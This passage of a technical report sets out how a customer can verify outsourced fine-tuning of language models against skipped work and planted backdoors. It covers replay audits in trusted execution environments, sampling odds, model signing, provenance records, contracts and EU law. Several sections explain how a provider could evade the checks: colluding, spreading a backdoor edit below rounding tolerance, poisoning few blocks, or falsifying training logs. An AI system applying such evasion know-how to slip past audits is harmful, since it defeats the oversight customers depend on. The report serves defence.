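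RTTD needed about six honest providers to get more than 95% of verdicts right, so only two of eight providers could be malicious.

Jia and colleagues also assume that malicious providers don't collude or use the same backdoor. They tested a milder violation of this assumption by having three providers, one of them malicious, each repeat the same sub-run five times. The malicious provider returned five copies of the same backdoored model, and RTTD still detected it because ten of the 15 models came from honest providers. They warn that RTTD could make many mistakes if there are at least as many colluding providers as honest ones.

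For example, if eight of 16 providers are honest, their models form 28 pairs, so RTTD searches for 28 distances that lie close together. Eight colluders that return the same file also form 28 pairs, all with a distance of zero. That is the tightest possible cluster, so RTTD would misidentify the colluders as the honest group. Competing cloud companies are unlikely to conspire, but several could unknowingly use the same compromised subcontractor.

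The chance of catching a backdoor planted in a single step equals the share of steps that the customer replicates. For a 10% chance, the insurer would have to send 375 of its 3,750 steps to seven additional providers. That adds 2,625 steps, or 70% of the original job, and exposes up to 6,000 letters to all seven. If the backdoor was planted during a sub-run that nobody replicated, later checks wouldn't reveal it, because RTTD evaluates only the changes made during each sub-run.

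Zest also works only for models that choose from fixed categories. Jia and colleagues know of no suitable measure for models that write text, so the insurer couldn't yet use RTTD for a model that drafts assessments.

### AFTUNE: checking blocks inside a TEE

A company that keeps its model secret won't give the weights to an auditor or a competitor. AFTUNE, the system from Jin and colleagues, runs the check on the provider's machines inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the insurer gets the verdict but never sees the weights. The TEE in their experiments had only 16 GB of memory, too little for a full training step of a large language model, so AFTUNE divides the run into smaller blocks.

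Each block covers a few neighbouring layers and a few consecutive steps. If the insurer's model has 32 layers, blocks of four layers and four steps form a grid of 8 × 938 = 7,504 blocks. One of them covers layers 5 to 8 during steps 901 to 904.

The provider stores what enters and leaves each block, called the block's boundary states, and sends their hashes to the insurer during training. For a block covering layers 5 to 8 and steps 901 to 904, activations come in from layer 4 and go out to layer 9 in the forward pass, and gradients go the opposite way in the backward pass. The boundary states also include the weights and the optimizer's averages before step 901 and after step 904.

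To check a block, the TEE does the following:

1. It loads the boundary states and compares their hashes with those the insurer received.
2. For each step, it runs the forward pass through the four layers and compares the resulting activations with the stored ones.
3. It runs the backward pass, compares the gradients and updates the weights.
4. After the last step, it compares the weights and the optimizer's averages with the stored ones.

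The comparisons allow small differences, because the TEE runs on an ordinary processor and rounds differently from the GPU.

The provider computes the hashes itself, so it could hash false values. But each block's output is the next block's input, and a single hash covers both, so a provider that changes a value at a boundary has to falsify the calculation in at least one of the two blocks. The provider can't choose the chain's starting values for this job, because they are the insurer's own letters and assessments and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract.

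The insurer should pick its blocks only after the provider has sent every hash. If the insurer starts checking during training, the provider can see when the TEE is active and may learn which kinds of block the insurer tends to skip.

Jin and colleagues measured these costs for full fine-tuning on 2,048 examples:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Stored data | TEE time per block |
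|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

These figures are for the simple update rule. With AdamW and blocks of four layers and eight steps, the extra time for Llama rose from 21% to 33% and the stored data from 146 to 207 GB. LoRA reduced them to about 17% and 118 GB. It doesn't save more space because the provider still has to store the activations and gradients. At that rate, the insurer's three epochs would produce about 3.4 TB.

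The provider can save space by storing fewer checkpoints and recomputing the missing ones when the insurer asks for a block. The recomputed weights must produce the original hash, so AFTUNE also needs repeatable arithmetic in this case.

The tolerance in the comparisons is a possible weakness. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor all at once required changing the weights by orders of magnitude more than the rounding error. But a provider that spread the change evenly over 938 stretches of four steps would need to make only about a thousandth of it in each. Jin and colleagues' tests don't rule out this kind of gradual change, which Xia and colleagues worry about.

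### How many blocks to check

Suppose the insurer checks a share π of the blocks, chosen at random, and the provider has altered k of them. Each altered block escapes with probability 1 − π. All k escape with a probability of about (1 − π)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

The formula is approximate because the insurer never picks the same block twice. With N blocks in total and n checked, the exact chance is 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n). The approximate formula gives almost the same result when N is large.

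A provider that wants to avoid detection will alter as few blocks as possible. If it replaces 200 of the insurer's examples with poisoned ones, at 16 per batch, it can put them in 13 consecutive steps, which fit in four blocks of four steps each. Only the blocks containing the model's first layers (the input blocks) receive the text directly, so the poisoned examples appear in four of the 938 input blocks. Checking 10% of the input blocks catches the provider 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and checking half of them catches it 94% of the time.

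Jin and colleagues give a more favourable example from an earlier backdoor experiment with 1,401 poisoned examples. These fill at least 22 input blocks, so checking 10% of the blocks detects the poisoning about 90% of the time. But some backdoors need far fewer examples; Wen and colleagues used 90.

| Poisoned examples | Altered input blocks | Caught by a 10% check | Caught by a 25% check | Caught by a 50% check |
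|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 19% | 44% | 75% |
| 200 | 4 | 34% | 68% | 94% |
| 1,401 | 22 | 90% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The figures in the table apply if the provider trains on each poisoned example only once. If the backdoor worked only after three passes over the 200 examples, the provider would have to alter at least ten blocks, and checking 10% of the blocks would catch the provider 65% of the time.

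Checking only input blocks could also miss a provider that feeds in the correct text but computes the loss against a different assessment. The false calculation would take place in the last layers, so the insurer should check some of those blocks too.

Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for other deviations, using Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps:

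| Deviation | Share of all blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Half the steps skipped | 5% | 99.3% |
| A quarter of the steps skipped | 5% | 87.3% |
| 10% of the examples poisoned | 20% | 35.9% |
| 10% of the examples poisoned, with only input blocks checked | 10% | 97.8% |
| All layers replaced at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| 20% of the weights edited at one step | 30% | 51.4% |
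| 10% of the weights edited at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The 97.8% fits the formula only if the 10% means 10% of all blocks, which is enough to cover at least 80% of the input blocks. Checking only 10% of the input blocks would catch this attack less than a fifth of the time.

Random checks therefore work well against a cost-cutting provider, which has to skip many steps to save much money. They are much weaker against a malicious provider that edits the weights once. If the edit fits into a single block, the chance of catching it is at most the share of blocks the insurer checks.

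For a job as small as the insurer's, it may be better to check every block than to sample. With LoRA and blocks of four layers and eight steps, checking one block of Llama-3.1-8B took 34 seconds. Checking all 3,752 blocks would take about 36 hours in one TEE, or less than four hours split across ten.

If the insurer is allowed to see the weights, it could repeat the entire run on a rented GPU of the same type. This would take between 22 minutes and two hours, judging by the training speeds that Jin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B. The insurer would still need someone who can run the software, ideally someone who doesn't work for the provider.

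### Using the training records to choose steps

For longer jobs, an auditor may want to focus on steps that look suspicious. In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues have the provider record the loss and the size of the weight update at every step. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these values are, takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15% and picks the rest at random.

This helped with some deviations but not others. In tests with 200 training steps, the researchers quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. The top 15% included three of the five in every run, so 19 checks were enough for a 90% chance of picking at least one. Purely random selection would have needed 74. When the researchers skipped five updates instead, the top 15% included none of them in two of three runs, and the auditor would have needed 92 checks for the same chance.

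The provider also writes the records used for the ranking. When the researchers replaced the unusual values with ordinary ones, the top 15% included none of the altered steps, and the auditor again needed 92 checks. The ranking can help find a careless provider's mistakes, but random selection is safer against a provider that falsifies its records.

Xia and colleagues also ran a complete audit of a 100-step LoRA job on a 7-billion-weight model. They had planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. The auditor picked ten steps at random and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the replayed one was 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because it had to start each check from an earlier checkpoint. The audit took 145 seconds, and the training took 363.

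### Tampering that replay misses

Like a cryptographic proof, replay can't reveal poisoned examples in the agreed dataset or a backdoor in the base model.

The provider can also tamper with the model after making its last commitment. An insurer that receives the weights can hash them and compare the result with the final hash in the training record. An insurer with only API access can't hash the weights, so it also has to check the model's answers.

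AFTUNE can do this by storing activations while the model answers and recomputing parts of the forward pass in the TEE. For Llama-3.1-8B, this made answers 4% to 14% slower and added 1 to 4 MB of stored data per request. A check took 6 to 13 seconds.

However, many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is too coarse for these checks because it keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. When Jin and colleagues recomputed activations in this format, the rounding errors were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the model's answer. An error limit loose enough to accept unaltered answers would therefore also let altered ones through.

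They note that working out such a change takes time, which a provider may not have while a user waits for an answer. But if the insurer sends its letters in the evening and collects the assessments in the morning, the provider has all night to work it out.

With 32-bit numbers, the rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below any change that altered an answer in the tests. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking served answers. The weights of the insurer's model would then need 32 GB of memory instead of 16 GB, so the provider would probably charge more for answers the insurer can check.

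## Contracts, limited access, provenance and law

Every check described so far costs money and misses something, so the insurer benefits from having less to check. It can restrict what the provider can access during the job and what the finished model can do afterwards.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the insurer's own cloud account | The provider keeping the letters on its systems, or later serving another model | Added examples or edited weights during the job |
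| Removing personal data first | Leaks of names, addresses and policy numbers | Leaks of the insurer's payment criteria, and most kinds of tampering |
| Credentials that expire with the job | Copying letters or changing files after the job | Copies someone made during the job |
| Different people for training and approval | One person releasing an untested or swapped model | A backdoor that passes the approver's tests |
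| An adapter instead of full weights | Hidden changes to the base model's weights | A backdoor in the adapter |
| Limits on the deployed model's tools and permissions | Losses beyond the limits | Wrong assessments within the limits |

Training in the insurer's own account protects the letters only if the insurer also blocks outgoing connections. Otherwise, an engineer who can open the letters can copy them out. Someone at the insurer has to set this up, and the insurer may have hired a provider because it lacks people who can.

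Some cloud companies offer a compromise. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a framework in October 2026 that lets customers keep the encryption keys on their own systems. CoreWeave's staff get access only for tasks the customer has authorised, and a machine may have to prove what it is running before it receives a key. These are the company's own claims, and at the time it was still planning how to protect data while the chips are processing it.

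The owner of a proprietary model has little reason to let the insurer train it in the insurer's account, where someone could copy the weights. The company OPAQUE has proposed a standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that locks weights to approved hardware, which might make the arrangement acceptable to the owner. But the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

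To remove personal data, the insurer can replace names and policy numbers with placeholders. It should do the same to new letters before the deployed model reads them, which also disables any trigger made from a name or policy number. Triggers based on an ordinary phrase or the letter's length would still work. Even with placeholders, other details can identify a person, such as an unusual accident in a small village.

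Separate approval works best when it applies to one exact file. The approver hashes the model after testing it, and the insurer's software does not load any file with a different hash. Google (2025) points out that every handover between training, storage and use gives an intruder a chance to alter the model.

Limits on the deployed model are the only measure in the table that still helps if every check has missed a backdoor. Suppose the insurer's software needs a claims handler's approval for any payment above €500 and pays at most €5,000 a day in total. A fraudster who knows the trigger can then take no more than €5,000 a day through automatic payments.

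A handler who has read 100 sensible drafts may not read the next one carefully, so the handler's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The insurer could have handlers assess ten of the 200 daily letters without seeing the drafts, then compare their assessments with the drafts. Each letter with the trigger would have a 5% chance of being checked this way, so a fraudster who sent 14 such letters would have about an even chance of having at least one checked.

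### What a signature on a model shows

A digital signature lets the insurer check that its files are the ones a particular party signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has a standard format for signing models. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project, and version 1.0 of the software came out in April 2025, as announced by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It works like this:

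1. The signer's software computes a hash of every file in the delivery, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the hashes, and the signer signs the whole list with a secret key. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
3. The insurer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

The check fails if anyone changes a single weight or replaces one of the smaller files after signing. Covering the smaller files matters because a model repository can include code that runs when someone loads the model, as *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) explains.

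The insurer also has to specify whose signature it expects, because anyone can create a valid signature with their own key. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command that verifies a model takes the signer's claimed identity as an input.

NVIDIA signs the models it hosts when it publishes them in its catalogue, so an insurer that picks one as its base model can verify the files before fine-tuning starts. If the provider returns an adapter, the base files don't change. NVIDIA's signature still covers them, and the provider has to sign only the adapter. If the provider returns full weights, fine-tuning has changed the files that NVIDIA signed, and the insurer has only the provider's signature on the result.

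That signature shows that the files came from the provider and that no intruder swapped or changed them in transit. In a dispute, the provider also couldn't easily claim that the insurer had altered the model. But a provider that planted a backdoor can still produce a valid signature for the backdoored files.

### Records of how a model was made

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, separates claims that a file is intact from claims about the process that produced it, and treats signing as the foundation for both (CoSAI, 2025). Two kinds of record cover the process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a software industry framework, includes a provenance record that describes how someone built a product. For the insurer's job, the record would include the base model's hash, the dataset's hash, the training code and the settings. A bill of materials lists a model's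 components, such as datasets, base models and software packages. Software can store both records and the signature in the same format for signed statements (ralphbean, *OMS model signature and other attestations*).

How much such a record proves depends on who signs it. At SLSA's higher levels, the platform that runs a build signs the record, and at the highest build level, the people who ordered the build can't access the signing key. This works well for a software company that builds its product on another company's platform. But a fine-tuning provider often controls both the job and the platform, so its signed record is still only the provider's own claim. The record would be stronger evidence if the job ran in the insurer's account and the cloud company signed it.

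The tools for this are incomplete. OpenSSF's format has an optional section for extra information, which could hold a dataset's hash, but support for it is planned and not yet available. Many models also lack basic provenance information. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

A model released under one company's name may be built on another company's weights. Cisco found in public documentation that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. This can matter to a customer with rules about origin. A March 2026 draft clause for US government contracts would require all AI to be developed in the United States and ban foreign components, according to Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*. A Nemotron model built on Qwen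 would presumably violate that clause, even though an American company released it.

A customer that holds the weights can test a claim about a model's origin. Cisco has published the Model Provenance Kit, which compares two models' settings, tokenizers and weights and estimates whether they share an origin. If the insurer subtracts the agreed base model's weights from those of the delivered model and finds very large differences, the kit could help it find out which model the provider started from.

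It wouldn't catch every substitution. Its first stage can classify two models as related because their architectures are identical, without loading any weights. An incorrect revision of the agreed base model would therefore pass, as would a version edited to stop refusing requests. To detect those, the insurer needs exact hashes or the subtraction.

Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, are a poor substitute for records. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evaluations in which fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model could make its watermark undetectable.

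### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its rule, as quoted by Help Net Security, is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company first uses a signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, because test results apply only to the file that was tested. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

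The rule works better for a downloaded base model than for an outsourced job, because the insurer can compare its downloaded copy with a published original. A model tuned for one customer has no published original, and the chain of signatures begins with the company whose work the insurer wants to check. To check the tuning, the insurer needs evidence about the training as well as a signature.

Microsoft and NVIDIA don't expect checks before deployment to catch everything. Because retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears, they recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as filtering inputs, moderating outputs, limiting the number of requests and having people oversee the results. They also advise companies to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes to the repositories that distribute a model. Safeguards that a model's developer runs itself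 "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

The guidance sorts risks into five categories, which are divided into 30 narrower types. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools based on the same classification. It combines shared definitions of the risks with tests and further training to reduce them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The insurer could use the tests to see whether fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals, but not to find a secret trigger.

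### Contract terms that make checks possible

Most checks need records that only the provider can create, so the insurer has to agree on them before the job starts. The services covered earlier offer some of what it needs:

| Term | Why the insurer needs it | What services offer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed job specification | To have something to compare the run with | OpenAI's documented example leaves three main settings on "auto"; Fireworks' Training API lets the customer run the training loop |
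| Retained checkpoints and logs | To replay steps when a problem appears months later | Fireworks deletes intermediate checkpoints after 30 days; Tinker keeps saved ones until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Audit rights | To let a checker see the records and choose which steps to replay | AWS customers who control their key can see Bedrock's requests for it, but this log doesn't cover the training steps |
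| Notice of subcontractors | To know who else can reach the letters or the model | OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab name other companies that process data for them |
| Deletion | To reduce later leaks | Most stored files go when the customer asks, but Thinking Machines Lab's rule for confidential information exempts ordinary backups |

For replay, the contract should also require the provider to send its hashes before the insurer picks any steps, and the specification should fix the type of GPU and require repeatable arithmetic.

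Retaining checkpoints takes little storage with LoRA. A rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices in Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million weights. At 12 bytes for each weight and its two AdamW averages, a checkpoint takes about 0.5 GB. If the provider saves one every 50 steps, the checkpoints for the whole run take about 38 GB. Full fine-tuning would need about 80 GB per checkpoint, or 6 TB for the run.

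Once the insurer has downloaded the checkpoints, it can have the provider delete its own copies. If the model is proprietary and the insurer can't download anything, the contract has to require the provider to keep the checkpoints until a set date.

Subcontractors can be hard to identify from outside. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) records that developers can tune Microsoft's MAI models through Baseten, Fireworks and OpenRouter. OpenRouter mainly forwards requests to models that other companies host. A customer that uses it may therefore depend on Microsoft, OpenRouter and a third company that runs the machines.

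Liability gives the provider a financial reason to keep to the agreement. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × F > S

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and S is what the provider gains by cheating. Suppose the insurer pays €1,500, and skipping half the steps saves the provider €500. Jin and colleagues calculated that checking 5% of the blocks would catch this 99.3% of the time, so having to refund the fee would be enough of a deterrent.

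Penalties are much less effective against a backdoor. When someone edits 10% of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks catches it 50% of the time. If control of the model is worth €500,000 to a fraudster, the penalty would have to exceed €1 million to deter them. Cloud contracts often limit liability to about a year's fees, and some legal systems don't enforce penalties far out of proportion to the customer's interest. An employee who takes a bribe to plant the backdoor isn't a party to the contract.

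The insurer may also have nobody to claim from if the fault lies in the base model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that companies that run open-weight models themselves may get no indemnity for harmful or inaccurate answers.

A large cloud company probably won't rewrite its standard terms for a €1,500 job, but a smaller provider might. An insurer that has the work done in its own account can create many of the records itself.

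### Data protection law

If the letters contain personal data and EU law applies, some of these terms are compulsory. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls the insurer the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data. A provider that handles the data on the insurer's behalf is a processor. Article 28 allows the insurer to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a binding contract under which the provider must:

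- process the data only on the insurer's documented instructions;
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure;
- get written permission before it brings in another processor, or, if it has general permission, announce changes so that the insurer can object;
- delete or return the data at the end, as the insurer chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy;
- give the insurer the information it needs to confirm compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

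If a subcontractor fails to protect the data, the original provider remains fully liable to the insurer. Breaches of Article 28 can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These audit rights cover the handling of personal data, so they don't clearly entitle the insurer to check whether the provider ran three epochs or one. A provider that skips two epochs only processes the letters fewer times. Using the letters to train a model for someone else would break the rule on instructions, and the law would treat the provider as a controller for that use. An insurer that wants to replay training steps should add a separate right to do so to the contract.

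Anonymising the letters is a form of processing personal data, so the insurer should check that it may lawfully permit the anonymisation before accepting a clause like Thinking Machines Lab's on anonymised data.

Deleting the letters may not be enough either. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Whether it counts as anonymous depends partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a checkpoint can reproduce parts of claim letters, the duty to delete may therefore apply to the checkpoint too.

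### When fine-tuning brings duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently from this report, to mean a company that develops a model or AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, summarise the training data and adopt a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.

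In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on these duties. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the guidelines use the amount of computation:

C_modification > C_original / 3

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. If the modifier can't find out or estimate C_original, it uses a third of 10²³. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵.

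The insurer is nowhere near this limit. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight and token. Even with 1,000 tokens for each letter and its assessment, three epochs over 20,000 examples need

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

A third of 10²³ is more than 11,000 times as much. A customer that crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification.

Outsourcing raises the question of who made the modification. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that "has" a model developed, and in one example in the guidelines, the provider is a company that commissions a model and then puts it on the market. Both suggest that the customer is responsible, at least if it offers the tuned model under its own name. However, the guidelines' passage on modification refers to a "downstream modifier" and gives no example in which one company supplies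 the data and another runs the training. A fine-tuning company that offers the result under its own name might also fit the definition.

The texts don't settle every such case, so the parties to a very large job should agree on who keeps the documentation. For a small job, the Act's rules on high-risk systems are more likely to matter, because they have no compute threshold and depend on what a system is used for, such as pricing life or health insurance.

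### Government guidance on third-party models

Official guidance mostly recommends the same precautions. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI development with partner agencies. The guidelines advise developers to treat third-party models and weight files as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them on import.

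In April 2024, the US National Security Agency, CISA, the NCSC and others added advice on deployment, telling organisations to verify a model's origin with hashes and signatures and to inspect the model in a separate, secure environment before tuning or using it. For the insurer, this means opening the delivered files on a machine with no access to its claims system. That isolates any malicious code in the files, but the inspection could miss a backdoor in the weights that becomes active later.

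In May 2025, CISA and its partners recommended that organisations track where datasets come from and use hashes and signatures to detect changes. This would help the insurer if someone altered the letters after it had collected them, but not if a contractor had originally written bad assessments.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework deals more with management than with technical tests. It recommends that organisations have policies for the risks of third-party software and data, keep monitoring pre-trained models, and plan for the failure of high-risk third-party systems. The insurer could prepare for such a failure by keeping its previous model, or enough claims handlers to work without one. The framework is voluntary, but the insurer could make parts of it binding by writing them into the contract.

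### Matching the safeguards to the job

Few jobs justify every safeguard. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* bases the strictness of the checks on how much authority an outside file gets. On its scale, the same model may score 1 or 2 in an experiment and 3 in production or a regulated process.

Besides its claims model, the insurer might order one that sorts incoming post by department and one that ranks calls to its medical emergency line by urgency. Errors in ranking calls are much more serious, because a caller ranked too low could die, whereas a wrongly sorted letter wastes a few minutes.

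Confidentiality and safety sometimes conflict. Hiring a second provider would give the insurer another adapter to compare with the first, but that provider would also see the data. For the claims model, the insurer should therefore train any second adapter itself. For the emergency line, it may accept the extra exposure once it has removed the callers' names.

| Safeguard | Sorting post (low stakes) | Claim letters (confidential) | Emergency line (safety-critical) | Reason |
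|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove personal details the task doesn't need | Replace names and policy numbers before training and use | Remove names but keep medical details | The provider can't leak what it never receives, but missing symptoms could make the model dangerous |
| Place of training | Managed service | Insurer's own account, with outgoing connections blocked | Insurer's own account | The insurer controls the copies and the records |
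| Delivery | API access is enough | Adapter | Adapter on a base model with a verified signature | The insurer can rule out changes to the base weights |
| Approval | One person tests the model | A second person approves the exact file | A second person approves it, with a medical expert | Nobody can release a model alone |
| Training evidence | Written settings | Checkpoints that the insurer keeps | Replay of the whole run | An exact replay takes hours at this size, which is cheap compared with an injury |
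| Comparison of weights | None | With a second adapter that the insurer trains | With a second provider's adapter | Differences show where to look for added behaviour |
| Limits in use | Staff redirect wrongly sorted letters | Payment caps, and some assessments made without the draft | The model can move a call up the queue but never down | The limits still apply if the other safeguards miss a backdoor |
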